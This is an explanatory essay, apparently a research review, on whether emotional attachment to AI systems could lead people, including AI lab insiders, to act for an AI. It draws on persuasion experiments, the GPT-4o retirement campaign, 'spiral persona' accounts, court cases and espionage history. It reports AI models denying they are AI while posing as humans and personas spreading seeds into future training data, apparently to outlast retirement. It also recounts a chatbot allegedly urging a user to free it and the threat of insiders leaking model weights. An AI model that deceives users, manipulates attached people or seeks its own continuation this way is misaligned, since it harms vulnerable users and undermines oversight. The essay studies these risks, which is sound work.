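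The syndicates, which have a strong financial incentive to get this right, evidently treat winning trust and using it as two different skills. Their workers also drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, so those who pay are a small and unusual fraction of the people first messaged. The victims' losses therefore don't show how often affection leads to compliance. Someone who wanted a particular laboratory's secrets would have much less choice of targets, because only a few people would have access.

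### An experiment with one human and one AI friend

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the befriending. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp, chatting with each for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Participants learned only afterwards that one of the two was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The human and the AI both followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, with romance left out.

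On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. In questionnaires afterward, participants reported trusting the AI more overall (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if participants trusted both equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004). It was smaller for reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, and could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

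Participants also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called it "almost addictive". Several were suspicious at times, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. Even mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name did little harm.

The evidence for a gap in trust is reasonably strong for a study of this size. The evidence for a gap in compliance, which matters more here, is much weaker. The paper describes the compliance gap as significant but reports no test of it and doesn't give the number of people behind each percentage. With 22 participants, the percentages must correspond to 10 people and 4 people.

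Each participant received both requests, so the right test is a paired one. Only people who installed one partner's app and not the other's help to show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have installed the human's app as the AI's. The result then depends on how many people installed both apps, which isn't in the paper.

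| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the human | Exact p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.180 |

In the first row, for example, the p-value is the probability that six fair coins all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. The difference passes the conventional threshold of 0.05 only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI, which is possible because some people are generally compliant. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would comply with both on average (10 × 4 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.8), and p would be about 0.11. So the AI probably did better, but a sample of 22 people is too small to establish it.

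### Other explanations for the gap

Even if the gap is real, trust may not be the cause. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human suggested a puzzle app, and the AI suggested a productivity app that it had said two days earlier it was helping a friend improve. Some people who would ignore a recommendation for a puzzle app would probably do a small favour for a friend of a friend.

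The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive, so the comparison may overstate the AI's advantage. But part of that advantage came from keeping the conversation going, which a real attacker would also benefit from.

Another 10 people enrolled but withdrew before the end, which the researchers put down to lack of time or interest. Counting all 10 as refusing both requests would lower the compliance rates to 31% and 13%. It wouldn't change the paired test, because someone who refuses both partners favours neither. The withdrawals do suggest, though, that the 22 who stayed were the ones who enjoyed this sort of conversation.

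Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants may have installed the app because a researcher seemed to want them to. The researchers also measured trust after the request, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just done the partner a favour. The paper doesn't report whether the people who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app.

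A larger gap in the design is that no participant received the request from a stranger. The experiment compares a human friend with an artificial one, each known for a week, so it can't show that the week of friendship raised compliance. Perhaps 10 of the 22 would have installed the productivity app on the first day.

Participants also believed that the AI was human. The study is therefore relevant to misuse, such as an attacker using an AI under a false name to befriend an employee online. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that users know is an AI. In the German experiments on self-disclosure, people felt less close to a partner when they knew it was an AI, and they might also be less willing to do it favours.

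### Why the safety filters missed it

In the last part of the study, the researchers tested whether existing safeguards would detect such a scam. They set up models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person and asked them directly whether they were AIs. The models denied it every time.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering the first two stages of the scam, and ran them through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, and the other two flagged 2% or less. But by Gressel and colleagues' count, the tools detected none of the scams, because every flag was a false alarm triggered by harmless remarks. For example, OpenAI's tool classified affectionate teasing as harassment.

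Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of dialogues from a tax scam, in which the fraudster makes threats and demands money. The romance dialogues stop before anyone asks for anything, and they contain little that a filter could flag by checking one message at a time. A filter that blocked them would also have to block many ordinary kind messages. The test used invented dialogues and tools designed mostly to detect abuse and toxic language, so it doesn't rule out that a detector could work if it tracked a whole relationship and flagged when a friend starts to ask for things. Gressel and colleagues recommend building such a detector.

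### Facts or rapport

If relationships were the main source of an AI's influence, a model that knew more about a person should be much more persuasive. In experiments on political opinion, it is only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested models that knew a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. The gains were small compared with those from using larger models or training them to persuade. The methods that did most for persuasion also tended to make the models state more facts that someone could check. (The models often got those facts wrong, as later work by some of the same researchers also found.)

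*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which AI systems and people argued for policies in text conversations, with large cash prizes for the best human persuaders. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

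The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made an average of 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have worked too.

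Human persuaders who reported relying on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But when the AI was slowed down, people's ratings of how well it understood them fell by 6.8 points out of 100, and their ratings of how strong its arguments were fell by 11.8. The slower AI may therefore have been less persuasive partly because people felt less rapport with it.

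These results count against the idea that an AI needs charm to change minds. We can learn much less from them about long relationships, because knowing someone's age and voting record is not the same as having their trust, and every persuader in the later experiments was a stranger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. Trust and argument could also work together. An engineer's trusted assistant could give her a dozen technical reasons why the second signature isn't needed tonight, and she might check fewer of them than if they came from a stranger.

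### From opinions to actions

Presenting facts is no longer more effective than other approaches when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI for about seven minutes, then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two studies, people the AI had tried to persuade were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with it about something else.

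The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and a second comparison, of eight strategies, also found no significant correlation. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with how far their opinions moved (r = 0.87), but not with how often they signed (r = −0.15). Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue raised signing the least, but still by 16.2 points. Leading people through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

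The study shows that an AI can persuade people it has just met to take a small action, so that kind of request doesn't require attachment. It doesn't show that rapport persuades people to act when facts don't, because none of the eight strategies relied on an existing relationship, and they differed only modestly.

The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already supported it. If the same holds inside a company, it would be easier for an AI to push a sympathetic employee into acting than to turn a loyal one against the company. An engineer who already thought her employer treated its models badly might need little persuasion. But signing a petition in one's own name is legal and takes a minute, so the pattern may not extend to a serious breach of duty.

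Donating money is a slightly harder test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with an unrelated chat. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so the right kind of information may help with action after all. But people also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI. When people were offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, the original conversations with the AI and the canvassers had no detectable effect on donations.

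An AI can influence people's choices even when they know its motives. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) again studied people who had no real relationship with the AI, in this case a shopping chatbot that promoted certain products. 55.5% of people chose a promoted product even though a label marked the product as sponsored and the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote some products. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 40.7% did.

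### Warmth and closeness when people know it is an AI

The experiments closest to the engineer's situation use an assistant that people know is artificial. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gave 407 British participants a fictional decision about a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Some participants got a neutral assistant and others a warm one, which greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis.

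Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. The warm version lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral version did. Mentioning the participant's job or hobbies had a similar effect, but an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither. Persuasion was lower among people who felt more emotional trust in the assistant and higher among those who thought it more competent.

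The assistant's manner hardly affected participants' decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The study had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so some might have changed their minds anyway. The study suggests that seeming competent matters more than seeming kind, at least when people judge a technical question. But praise and emojis in a conversation of a few minutes convey only limited warmth, and the decision had no real consequences.

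In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's AI remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and the third's had neither. People in all three groups felt a little closer to the AI with each session and became somewhat more willing to take its advice. Afterwards they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends or experts.

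The study ended with a small test of whether people would follow the AI against their own interests. Participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object, and believed that part of their bonus depended on the ideas being plausible. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People with a personalised AI accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. Those whose AI had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and could easily be due to chance.

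This is a useful negative result about personalisation, but it doesn't show whether closeness matters, because personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the AI. Everyone had also spent five days with the AI, so there was no comparison group of people who were new to it.

The longest of these experiments lasted three months. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. Average trust in it rose slightly over that time. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot in the final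 survey moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

So an unfamiliar chatbot that made its case at length did far better than a familiar assistant that dropped hints. Most of the difference probably comes from the hints. Four in ten participants never received one, and a typical conversation that included one devoted only 54 words to the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved somewhat more than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.38). People who received the altered assistant also found it more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

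The experiment is evidence against one kind of gradual persuasion, in which an assistant shifts someone's opinions without their noticing. Levy and colleagues' scenarios include a different kind, in which a long relationship makes someone more likely to agree to one direct request. Velez and colleagues didn't test that, because the people who had received hints for eight weeks spent their final conversation talking about autumn, with no such request.

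### How attachment could lead to compliance

Some research points the other way. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an earlier finding that building rapport with a conversational agent increases both trust in it and its influence. The paper is about something else and mentions the finding only in passing, and influence there does not necessarily mean that people will comply with requests that require a sacrifice.

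Interviews with users of companion apps suggest more specifically how trust in an AI could lead people to do what it asks. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that said they had needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, the conversation turned to his companion's feelings. Users in such situations could end up comforting the AI, even though they knew it was software.

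De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, proposes that a companion that simulates distress appeals both to people's desire for comfort and to their desire to look after those who depend on them, so leaving it feels like both a loss and neglect. If he is right, the risky bond may be one in which the user feels responsible for the AI, and a questionnaire about how much comfort the user gets from it could miss this.

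His own team's farewell experiment does not support the theory. Guilt had no measurable effect in it, though the participants had only just met the companion. Reassuring a chatbot also takes almost no effort, so a person who will tell an AI that she loves it may still be unwilling to break the law for it.

### The missing experiment

A search of research preprints found no experiment that varies how much of a relationship people have with what they know is an AI, then has the AI ask for something costly or against the rules. Each study above lacks at least one of these elements. Gressel and colleagues built up a relationship before making a request, but they hid the fact that participants were talking to an AI, and the request was harmless. Akbulut and colleagues came close, since participants knew they were talking to an AI and a bonus was apparently at stake, but all participants had known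 the AI for the same length of time.

Researchers could feasibly test this with a modest experiment. They could randomly assign people to use one assistant for a month or to meet it only on the last day, then have it make the same request of both groups. If 5% of the newcomers and 10% of the others would comply, about 870 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Akbulut and colleagues recruited more people than that. If the rates were 1% and 2%, the experiment would need about 4,600. Serious breaches of duty are presumably rarer still, and an attacker might need only one, so even a large trial could miss an effect big enough to matter.

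Experiments are also limited in what they can ask people to do. An ethics board might let researchers ask volunteers to break a promise or give up part of a bonus, but it would not let them ask a laboratory technician to leak something dangerous. Evidence about requests that serious has to come from what people have done for an AI outside of experiments.

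## Cases of people acting on behalf of an AI they were attached to

People have grieved for AI systems, campaigned to keep them running and published messages on their behalf. A lawsuit alleges that one man went out armed to rescue an AI. The milder acts are common enough for researchers to count. The few physical acts involve people who seem to have lost touch with reality, and it is often unclear whether the AI asked for anything.

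### Grief after an update

According to Boles, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT to study the grief that some users feel when a company changes their chatbot. The posts were from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's February 2023 update removed erotic roleplay, including for adult subscribers outside Italy, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

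The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this sort of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures are based on word counts, not diagnoses, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic about it than most users. Some of the extra negative posts about ChatGPT presumably came from people who just thought GPT-5 performed worse, though that is less likely to explain posts about losing someone.

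In August 2025, some ChatGPT users grieved and, within hours, began to campaign. Nobody has suggested that a chatbot asked them to grieve.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for the previous 15 months. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it could switch GPT-4o users to another model when a conversation turned emotional. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

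The protest therefore seems to have kept the model available for about six more months. This is a documented example of attached users helping to delay a company's withdrawal of an AI system. There were also other reasons for the delay. OpenAI later said that some users had needed more time to move their existing work, and a company has commercial reasons to keep a product that customers like.

Attachment was one of several motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users thought their companion could exist only in GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

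A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. The table shows the most common reasons. A post could count towards two of them.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
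| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |

Only 2.3% of the posts that could be classified were mainly about switching to something else. Many of these users evidently found no consolation in a newer model, even if it was better at most tasks.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the campaign as a grief reaction driven by attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities. This seems too simple, since many people in Lai's and Wu's figures complained about their work or their rights as paying customers. The same paper mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

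The way a company withdraws a model may also matter. In Lai's data, 51.6% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about rights, compared with 14.9% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The first group had only 31 posts, so 51.6% is only a rough estimate. Advance notice alone doesn't seem to prevent protest. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before the final retirement, and the number of posts then peaked.

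Both studies used public posts, not conversations with GPT-4o, so they can't show whether the model encouraged anyone to campaign. They also describe a small and very active group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Wu's percentages are approximate because the posts were classified with GPT-4o mini.

A member of OpenAI's technical staff who writes as "roon" publicly sided against the model in the campaign. Wu quotes his post from November 2025: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." We can't infer from one employee's remark how his colleagues felt.

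### Spreading the AI's messages

Some users spent much of their time publishing what an AI had written. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes these users, based on a review of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez calls the AI characters involved "spiral personas" because they repeatedly used spirals as a symbol of consciousness and unity among AIs.

In a typical case from April 2025, a user reported that ChatGPT had "awakened", then introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto the persona had written. Within a month or two, the pair had a project, such as a forum, a website or a campaign for AI rights. Many users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail for another model to adopt it. Some #keep4o users, by contrast,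 thought their companion couldn't leave GPT-4o. By July, some accounts posted almost entirely AI-written text.

Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models. A misaligned AI trying to outlast its own retirement might well ask people to do this. Lopez takes that possibility seriously, but thinks it more likely that nobody planned most of it. A persona that leads its user to post about it will appear in more places than one that doesn't, even if nobody intends it to.

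The posts are public, but who started the process is much harder to establish. Lopez reports that the AI often seemed to suggest moving a persona to another company's model. However, she found few full transcripts, and in those the user had often begun by pasting in a seed. When she tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, about half produced the intended kind of persona. So in at least some cases, the user had asked for an awakened AI before the AI made any requests.

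*Mind Viruses* (2026) offers some support for the unplanned explanation. Its experiments evolved ideas that spread from one AI agent to another, and the successful ones often mentioned resonance, persistence and an inevitable convergence. This language seemed mostly unrelated to what the ideas were about. Perhaps it passes easily between language models, which would explain why so many personas sounded alike. But the agents in the experiments may also have learned it from the posts of 2025.

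One reader objected to Lopez's comparison with parasites. The reader argued that if users believed the personas were suffering beings, they were acting out of misguided altruism, and that leaving out their beliefs was like describing Christians as carriers of an infectious text. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions don't make a parasite harmless, and that the AI had often also inflated users' sense of their own importance. The dispute seems to be partly about the word "parasite". In both accounts, people work for an AI because of what they believe about it, and an employee could come to believe the same things.

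Lopez's description is careful, but it is one person's work, and she doesn't say how many accounts fitted the pattern. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same search of Reddit, so it doesn't independently confirm hers. Private conversations provide stronger support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and found recurring themes of AI sentience, rituals and romantic attachment. According to Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* (2026), the logs came from only 19 people, who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots.

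The recruiting doesn't seem to have worked very well. Brinsa, citing *The Verge*, says that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement. Lopez noticed the phenomenon declining from August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, the model involved in most of her cases. Other users had already lost interest, most often because the AI told them too obvious a lie.

Lopez thought the strongest predictors of involvement were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. She was surprised that romantic roleplay didn't seem to be a factor. The users also included "successful developers", who are more likely than most people to have access to important computer systems.

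### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and two other offences, and received nine years in prison with a further five on licence (Lee, 2023, *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*).

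News coverage prominently featured Sarai, the companion Chail had created on Replika. According to The Journal (2023), when he told Sarai that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise". The reply encouraged him, but the idea didn't come from Sarai. Hilliard (2023) found in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, before joining Replika on 2 December. His stated motive was to avenge injustices including the 1919 Amritsar massacre.

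Attachment probably strengthened Chail's resolve. He told a psychiatrist that the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation. The psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another psychiatrist, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed that Chail was psychotic but also thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions.

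The same chatbot also helped to stop him. When Chail said in early December that he would probably die, Sarai answered that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that explanation.

Chail was acting on his own beliefs and did nothing for Sarai's benefit, so the case is weaker evidence of loyalty to an AI than its reputation suggests. It is better evidence that an agreeable chatbot can influence someone who is very ill, though not always consistently. Someone using an AI to direct an attack would want more control than Sarai had over Chail.

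### The allegations about Gemini

The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death alleges something much closer to an AI asking a person to act for it. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, and his father sued Google for wrongful death in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the complaint alleges that Gavalas began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as writing, and that by late September he was following instructions from an AI "wife" on missions to "liberate" it.

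According to the complaint, he went armed to a storage site near Miami International Airport on 29 September to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would give Gemini a body, but no truck came. The complaint also alleges that Gemini told him to leave no witnesses and later encouraged him to end his life so that they could be together.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the lawsuit. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) draws on the *Wall Street Journal*'s review of the conversation transcripts, which run to about 2,000 printed pages. They show Gemini sympathising with Gavalas over trouble in his marriage and, near the end, describing his death as a way for them to be together. Gemini also reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the role play then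 resumed. Jargon's account of the missions relies mostly on the complaint.

Google says Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. Google also says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. A court has to decide what the company is liable for, and Brinsa still described the claims as allegations in September 2026.

If the complaint is accurate, Gemini asked Gavalas to do something dangerous, apparently for its own benefit, and he tried to do it. This would be the clearest known case of a person becoming attached to an AI and then taking serious action at its request. It wouldn't show that Gemini was pursuing a goal, because a model that is only continuing a story can make the same requests as one that is trying to get a body. Gavalas would have had no way to tell which he was talking to.

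Gavalas went from ordinary use of the AI to the trip to Miami in only about two months, and his family knew of no history of mental illness. Until late September he ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief company. A background check when he was hired would not have revealed this risk. But there were signs later. He suddenly quit his job, and his father thought something was wrong.

According to Brinsa, the complaint alleges that his messages set off 38 internal "sensitive query" flags at Google but that Google never restricted his account. The family's lawyer told O'Brien that it wasn't clear whether a human reviewer had ever received the most alarming conversations (*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*, 2026). A company that monitors its employees' conversations with an AI would need someone to act on the flags.

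Brinsa also relays a BBC investigation of the case of Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland. After his cat died, Hourican spent hours a day talking to Ani, a character in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Ani told him that he had helped it approach full consciousness, and then that people were coming to kill him. He armed himself and went outside at 3 a.m., but nobody was there. Hourican acted mainly to protect himself, but he might not have believed the warning if he hadn't cared about the chatbot.

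### What carries over to employees

These cases are a poor guide to how often loyalty to an AI leads people to act. Wu's data includes 6,270 accounts, about one for every 30,000 of the 190 million daily users Lopez estimated ChatGPT had in 2025. But many attached users never posted under the hashtag, and many who did were defending a useful tool. The rate also covers only posting, which takes almost no effort. There isn't even a rough count of physical acts.

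The cases reached the public partly because they were so strange. Journalists have much more reason to write about a man who tries to rescue his AI wife than about an office worker who ignores an AI companion's odd request. People outside a company might also never hear of acts that would matter more, such as an engineer quietly giving a favourite model a little more access than it should have, or leaking a file without getting caught.

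Few of the people in these cases are known to have had access to anything that could cause a catastrophe. Wu did not try to identify who wrote the posts, so some of them could work in sensitive jobs. Gavalas had real responsibility at his father's company, but the alleged missions had nothing to do with it. Someone in the condition that he or Chail had reached would probably struggle to deceive colleagues for long.

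A calm person who was attached to an AI might be able to help it. Most #keep4o users wrote petitions and arguments, and many of Lopez's subjects kept up their projects for months. People this committed could be useful to an AI, or to someone using one, if they also had the right job. The cases show that such commitment can develop without anyone planning it, but not that it would survive a request to betray an employer, because there is no sign that anyone made one.

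A person may also have a motive first and then seek access. Months before he started talking to Sarai, Chail applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, and he later admitted that he did so partly to get close to the Royal Family. The police turned him down, and he abandoned his application to the Guards. He told a psychiatrist that he probably wouldn't have committed the offence if he had got the police job.

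## How insiders are recruited and what AI would change

Chail had a motive and looked for access, but an intelligence service usually starts with people who have access and looks for a reason they might abuse it. Criminal groups and political factions can do the same, and any of these groups could use AI for part of the work. Most of what researchers know about recruitment concerns spies, because governments have prosecuted hundreds of them and historians can now read some of the files that East German recruiters kept.

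### Why people spy

The older account of insiders' motives, known as MICE, lists money, ideology, coercion and ego, but not affection. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States.

In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Burkett argues that MICE (money, ideology, coercion and ego) is a misleading guide for officers who recruit spies, because it leads them to look for a weakness and use it for control. An agent who feels like hired help may supply unreliable information, and one who is blackmailed tends to be resentful and do as little as possible.

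Burkett would replace MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, stay consistent with earlier commitments, go along with people they like, and copy what others do. Favours, commitments and liking build up over repeated contact, so relationships matter much more here than in MICE. The officer goes from acquaintance to friend to confidant, until the agent feels perhaps nobody else really understands him. One of Burkett's examples is Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who sold secrets to the Americans in the 1950s. Popov needed money to support a wife and a mistress, but his American case officer also reminded him strongly of his older brother.

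Official figures are more useful here than Cialdini's experiments, which involved requests far smaller than treason, or a few hand-picked spy stories, which can't show how often liking matters. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2017), the fourth in a series of studies for the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. The table shows their strongest motives, grouped by when the offences began.

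| Strongest motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States. Ingratiation means spying to win the favour of someone such as a relative, a lover or a handler (the officer who manages a spy). Of these motives, ingratiation is the closest to what an AI skilled at forming relationships would exploit. It was the main motive for only 7 of the 67 people in the latest group, but it was at least part of the motive for 22 of them, compared with 6 of the 68 in the earliest group.

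Motives are hard to separate. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave secret documents to Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was working for a Chinese official. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and offered him a future partnership in a consulting firm. Herbig puts money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better career. It is hard to say how much he would have done for the same money from someone he disliked.

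Herbig inferred motives from public sources and calls the ranking subjective. Caught spies also tend to describe themselves generously, and helping a friend sounds better than needing money, so the figures for ingratiation could be too high.

European cases look broadly similar. A Swedish study covered 70 cases in 20 countries from 2008 to 2024. BB.LV's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026) reports that Russia had recruited two-thirds of the spies, and Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that more than half received money. A researcher interviewed for the Science Norway article thought that money and excitement mattered most, but also said recruiters are very good at making people feel valued.

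### East Germany's Romeo agents

The best-documented use of affection to obtain secrets is a programme run by Markus Wolf, who headed East Germany's foreign intelligence service for about 35 years. Wolf thought that blackmail was a poor way to secure loyalty and that secretaries often saw more than the men they worked for. He sent male agents, later known as Romeos, to court women who worked in West German government offices. He often chose these agents more for their affability and emotional intelligence than for their looks.

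The historian Gunnar Take researched the programme's origins, mainly by checking a 1974 dissertation by two East German intelligence officers against other archives, according to a feature in the NZ Herald. By the end of the 1980s, Wolf's agents had placed at least 40 women in the West German government. Researchers have identified 15 spies in the chancellor's office between 1949 and 1989. Twelve of them worked for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and most of those 12 were women whom Romeos had won over.

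Albert Weissbach, posing as a travelling salesman, met Erna Knaupmeier, a widowed telephonist in the chancellor's office. It took him about a year to begin an affair with her, and her son came to see him as a second father. In 1962, when Weissbach's cover was in danger, he begged her to move to the East with him, without telling her the real reason. She refused, but for months afterwards she paid the rent on his flat and sent him parcels and love letters. He seems to have obtained little useful intelligence from the relationship.

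Herbert Söhler courted Margarete Breitbach, a secretary to the chancellor's personal assistant. In 1959, after about two years together, he falsely told her that he worked for the Soviet army and asked her for secrets. She cried and agreed. She supplied minor information for a few months, then left her job and married a former boyfriend.

Both women were clearly attached to these men. Knaupmeier would do a great deal for Weissbach but would not leave her country for him, and Breitbach betrayed her employer but soon stopped. Wolf wanted a steady supply of documents, so a few months of them was little to show for years of work. A few months would be plenty for someone who wanted to steal an AI model's weights, which only need to be copied once.

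Later Romeos were more successful. CIA's *Romeo Spies*, a popular history, describes an interpreter at the American embassy who gave her lover thousands of secret documents during a 12-year relationship. At her trial in 1996, she mainly wanted to know whether he had really loved her. The judge concluded that "blind adoration" had led her to spy. This case is much stronger evidence than the chatbot experiments that attachment can cause serious betrayal, but her lover was a man she met in person every month.

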